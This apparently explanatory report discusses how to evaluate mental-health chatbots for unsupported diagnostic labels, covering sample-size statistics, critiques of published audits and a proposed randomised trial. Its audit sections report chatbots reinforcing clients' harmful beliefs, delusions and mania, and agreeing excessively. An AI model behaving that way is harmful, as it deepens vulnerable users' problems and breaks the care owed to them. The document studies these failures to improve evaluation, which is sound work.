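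The team should therefore fix the weights and the expected mix of users before it sees any results, ideally with the help of clinicians and people who have received diagnoses. It should also publish the four scores for each group, so that others can apply their own weights. A single weight for all wrong labels is crude, since some probably do more harm than others. Emergencies are better left out of the sum, because no number of avoided labels should make up for a chatbot ignoring someone who has taken an overdose.

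### How many conversations are enough

A chatbot that gives no unsupported labels in 300 independent conversations could still have a true rate of about 1 per cent. At that rate, each conversation has a 99 per cent chance of containing no unsupported labels, so the chance that all 300 contain none is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent.

When medical researchers see no harm in *n* people, they can estimate the upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval for the rate of harm as about 3 divided by *n*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to studying the harms of treatments, recommends this rule for samples of more than 30, along with a check on how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. At a rate of one per cent, a chatbot would produce 10,000 unsupported labels in a million conversations.

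The limit applies to each group separately. If only 300 of the 1,200 conversations involve ordinary distress, the rate of harmful labelling for people like the bereaved woman could still be 1 per cent, even if none of those 300 contains a harmful label.

The conversations also have to be independent. A team could get 300 conversations by running 30 cases ten times each, but if the chatbot either always or never fails on a given case, the team has only 30 independent results, and the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 10 per cent.

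A team comparing two systems would need nearly 700 independent conversations with each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between label rates of 10 and 15 per cent. Running the same cases through both systems can reduce that number.

### No diagnoses in 1,895 scenarios

*Deterministic Retrieval-Grounded Language Models for Clinical Counseling* (2026) reports that its counselling system produced no unintended diagnoses in 1,895 scenarios. The system looks up passages from clinical guidelines, and its instructions forbid diagnostic language. If the scenarios were independent and the check caught every diagnosis, the true rate in similar scenarios would probably be below about 1 in 630.

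Many of the scenarios weren't independent, however. The 1,895 scenarios included 783 English questions from a counselling website and 1,112 Chinese therapy sessions from *PsychEval* (2026), a benchmark that follows each client for 6 to 10 sessions. The benchmark contains only 369 cases, according to *PsyEvo* (2026), a later paper that uses it, so many of the 1,112 sessions must share a client. In the worst case, where every session with a client gives the same result, the upper limit for the Chinese scenarios rises from 0.27 to about 0.8 per cent.

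The claim also depends on what the check counted. The preprint calls its measure "direct diagnosis" but doesn't define the term or report how many diagnoses the check might miss. A check for direct statements could easily miss "You can recover from this illness," which implies a diagnosis without stating one. If the check caught only half of all diagnoses, the upper limit would double, even if the scenarios were independent.

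In 43 scenarios the system found no suitable passage and returned only "Insufficient local data to formulate response", so these replies could not fail the test. One went to someone who asked whether an ex-partner was "just simply a pathological liar", the kind of question that might prompt a diagnosis. The paper nevertheless reports zero system failures.

The researchers also tested versions without the guideline passages or the separate crisis filter, but they don't report how many diagnoses those versions produced. An ordinary model might also have produced no diagnoses in the same scenarios, so the result can't show that the design prevented labels.

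The study also did not measure how many people needed an assessment but were never told about it. A language model rated the replies for empathy, clinical quality and safety, and the average safety score was 4.61 out of 5. That average includes a reply to someone who wrote that they thought about death but were "not suicidal". The crisis filter told them to contact emergency services immediately.

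The study is decent evidence that a system banned from diagnosing rarely states a diagnosis outright in written scenarios, but much weaker evidence about harmful labelling, especially when a user keeps pressing.

### What two audits found

*How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice* (Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) studied language models instructed to act as counsellors in cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which helps people re-examine unhelpful thoughts. Over 18 months, seven trained peer counsellors held 110 sessions with the models, playing the client themselves. They discussed the models' behaviour in weekly meetings and kept revising the instructions. Three licensed psychologists then reviewed another 27 sessions, which the researchers had simulated from public transcripts of human counselling.

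The researchers listed 15 ethical violations. The models lectured clients, overlooked the importance of their culture and sometimes abandoned people in distress. In one simulated session, a client believed that her father wished she had never been born, and the model reinforced the belief instead of questioning it.

None of the 15 violations is an unsupported diagnosis. The closest is excessive agreement, which could lead a model to confirm a false self-diagnosis. The models also kept classifying quite different thoughts as "black-and-white thinking", a CBT term for seeing things in extremes. This mistake is similar to an unsupported diagnosis, although it labels a thought rather than a person.

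The audit is useful for finding kinds of failure that a developer might not think to test for. It can't show how common they are, because the researchers analysed the practitioners' observations rather than counting failures in a representative sample. The models tested were also old, ranging from GPT-3 to Claude 3.

The practitioners objected to phrases such as "I understand" and "I am so sorry" because a program has no feelings to share, and Iftikhar and colleagues list this "deceptive empathy" as a violation. Many users and model raters would probably rate the same phrases highly. All four sample replies to the bereaved woman begin "I'm so sorry about your dad", so these practitioners might have objected to every one. An empathy score should therefore depend mainly on whether the reply shows an accurate understanding of the user.

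Veith Weilnhammer, Matthew Nour and colleagues took a more quantitative approach with SIM-VAIL, an automated audit published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. The University of Oxford describes 810 conversations between nine models and simulated users with 30 profiles, an average of three for each profile with each model. Each profile combined one of five vulnerabilities, such as depression or mania, with one of six aims, such as getting the chatbot to agree or to play down a problem. A conversation could last ten turns, and the audit scored the replies on 13 kinds of risk (Becker's Behavioral Health's *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns*).

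Concerning replies were widespread, though less so in newer models. They were most common with simulated users who had psychosis or mania, and the risk tended to grow as a conversation went on. Replies that seemed supportive were often concerning because they reinforced the user's problem. When the researchers replaced one concerning reply early in a conversation, the next five turns were safer. This suggests that replacing the first reply that mentions "your ADHD" may prevent the chatbot from repeating the label in later replies.

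Neither the university nor Becker reports a separate result for diagnostic labels. The simulated users who want agreement resemble people who press for a diagnosis, but every profile has a psychological vulnerability, so the audit can't show how often people in ordinary distress would be falsely labelled. The university also warns against using the results to estimate how often problems occur in normal use, because the simulated users were deliberately difficult. The researchers have published the conversations, so another team could score them for unsupported labels with fairly little work.

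### Who should judge, and who should play the user

Human experts notice problems that nobody has defined yet. In *Expert and Interdisciplinary Analysis of AI-Driven Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (Moylan and Doherty, 2025), eight mental health professionals tried the chatbots Wysa and Replika and identified several possible harms, including generic care and users becoming dependent. Their trust ratings showed no significant difference between the two products, but with such a small group, only a large difference could have been detected.

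A model can rate thousands of conversations with the same instructions, which people can't do without getting tired. But it may fail to recognise the same errors as the chatbot under test, particularly if both come from the same company. Good overall agreement with clinicians doesn't rule this out. If only 1 per cent of conversations contain an unsupported label, a model rater that never finds one will still agree with the clinicians 99 per cent of the time.

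Clinicians are most useful for checking the model rater's work. They should read every conversation it flagged and a random sample of those it passed. If it passed 1,000 conversations and clinicians find two unsupported labels in a sample of 200, it probably missed about ten in total.

Simulated users let a team repeat the same conversation with many systems without putting real people at risk. In August 2026, Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, used 157 simulated users to test 77 model variants in more than 50,000 conversations about suicidal thoughts, psychosis and mania. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2 to 36 per cent of the relevant conversations, compared with 69 to 82 per cent for GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Because the rates differ so much between models, a developer has to repeat the test whenever the underlying model changes. The conversations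 cover only 157 invented people, so they are better for comparing models than for estimating how often real users encounter a problem.

OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymised information about how people use ChatGPT and Claude for mental health support, which made its simulated users more realistic. But simulated users can't feel ashamed of a diagnosis or put off seeing a doctor. The ratings of WiseMind's empathy have a similar limitation, because the raters were acting out scripted cases.

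Developers can only learn how a label affects users by studying real ones, but a transcript can't show whether someone who wrote about low mood has depression. After launch, a developer could invite a random sample of users to a clinical telephone interview and compare the results with what the chatbot told them. The sample should include people who stopped using the chatbot, since a bad label may have made them leave.

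### The missing trial

Measuring how much harm a label does requires the kind of randomised trial suggested earlier, with two chatbots that differ only in whether they name a condition. Testing with transcripts cannot measure this, however many are used.

The trial would recruit adults who want to talk to a chatbot about low mood. Half would use a version that says, when the evidence allows, "This could be depression." The other half would use a version that says, "These symptoms are worth discussing with a doctor." Both versions would use the same model, ask the same questions and give the same advice about getting help. The first version would only name a possibility because stating a diagnosis would be hard to justify ethically.

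Some participants will bring up depression themselves, as the bereaved woman did. The version that doesn't name conditions could acknowledge the word without applying it to them. Researchers should record who arrived with a label in mind and analyse those people separately, since the chatbot's wording may have less effect on them.

Every participant would have a diagnostic interview at the start, so that the researchers could separate the effects of correct and incorrect labels. The interviewer would not share the results with the chatbot, and would share them with participants only at the end of the trial. Anyone in danger or seriously ill would instead leave the trial and get help immediately. An ethics committee might still find the delay too long for people with depression, and the trial would then have to be shorter or limited to milder problems.

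Researchers would measure self-stigma, care-seeking and symptoms after one week and then at one, three, six and twelve months. With participants' consent, they should check care-seeking against medical records, counting both useful appointments and unnecessary treatment. They should monitor hopelessness and suicidal thoughts closely in the first month, when standard feedback in the DISCOVER trial was followed by more suicidal thoughts. An independent committee should be able to stop the trial if suicidal thoughts increase again.

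The trial would have to be large. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in care-seeking from 40 to 45 per cent, it would need about 1,500 people in each group to complete it. If 30 per cent dropped out, the researchers would have to recruit about 4,400 people in total. Detecting a small effect on self-stigma, with Cohen's *d* of 0.2, would require only about 400 people in each group, but to measure the effect separately in people with and without depression, each group would need about 400 of both.

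Developers could also use the results, rather than opinion, to decide how to weight errors in the scoring test. If naming depression led many ill people to see a doctor and barely affected anyone else, missed needs should count for much more than unsupported labels. If it mostly left healthy people believing they were ill, a system that rarely named conditions should score higher.
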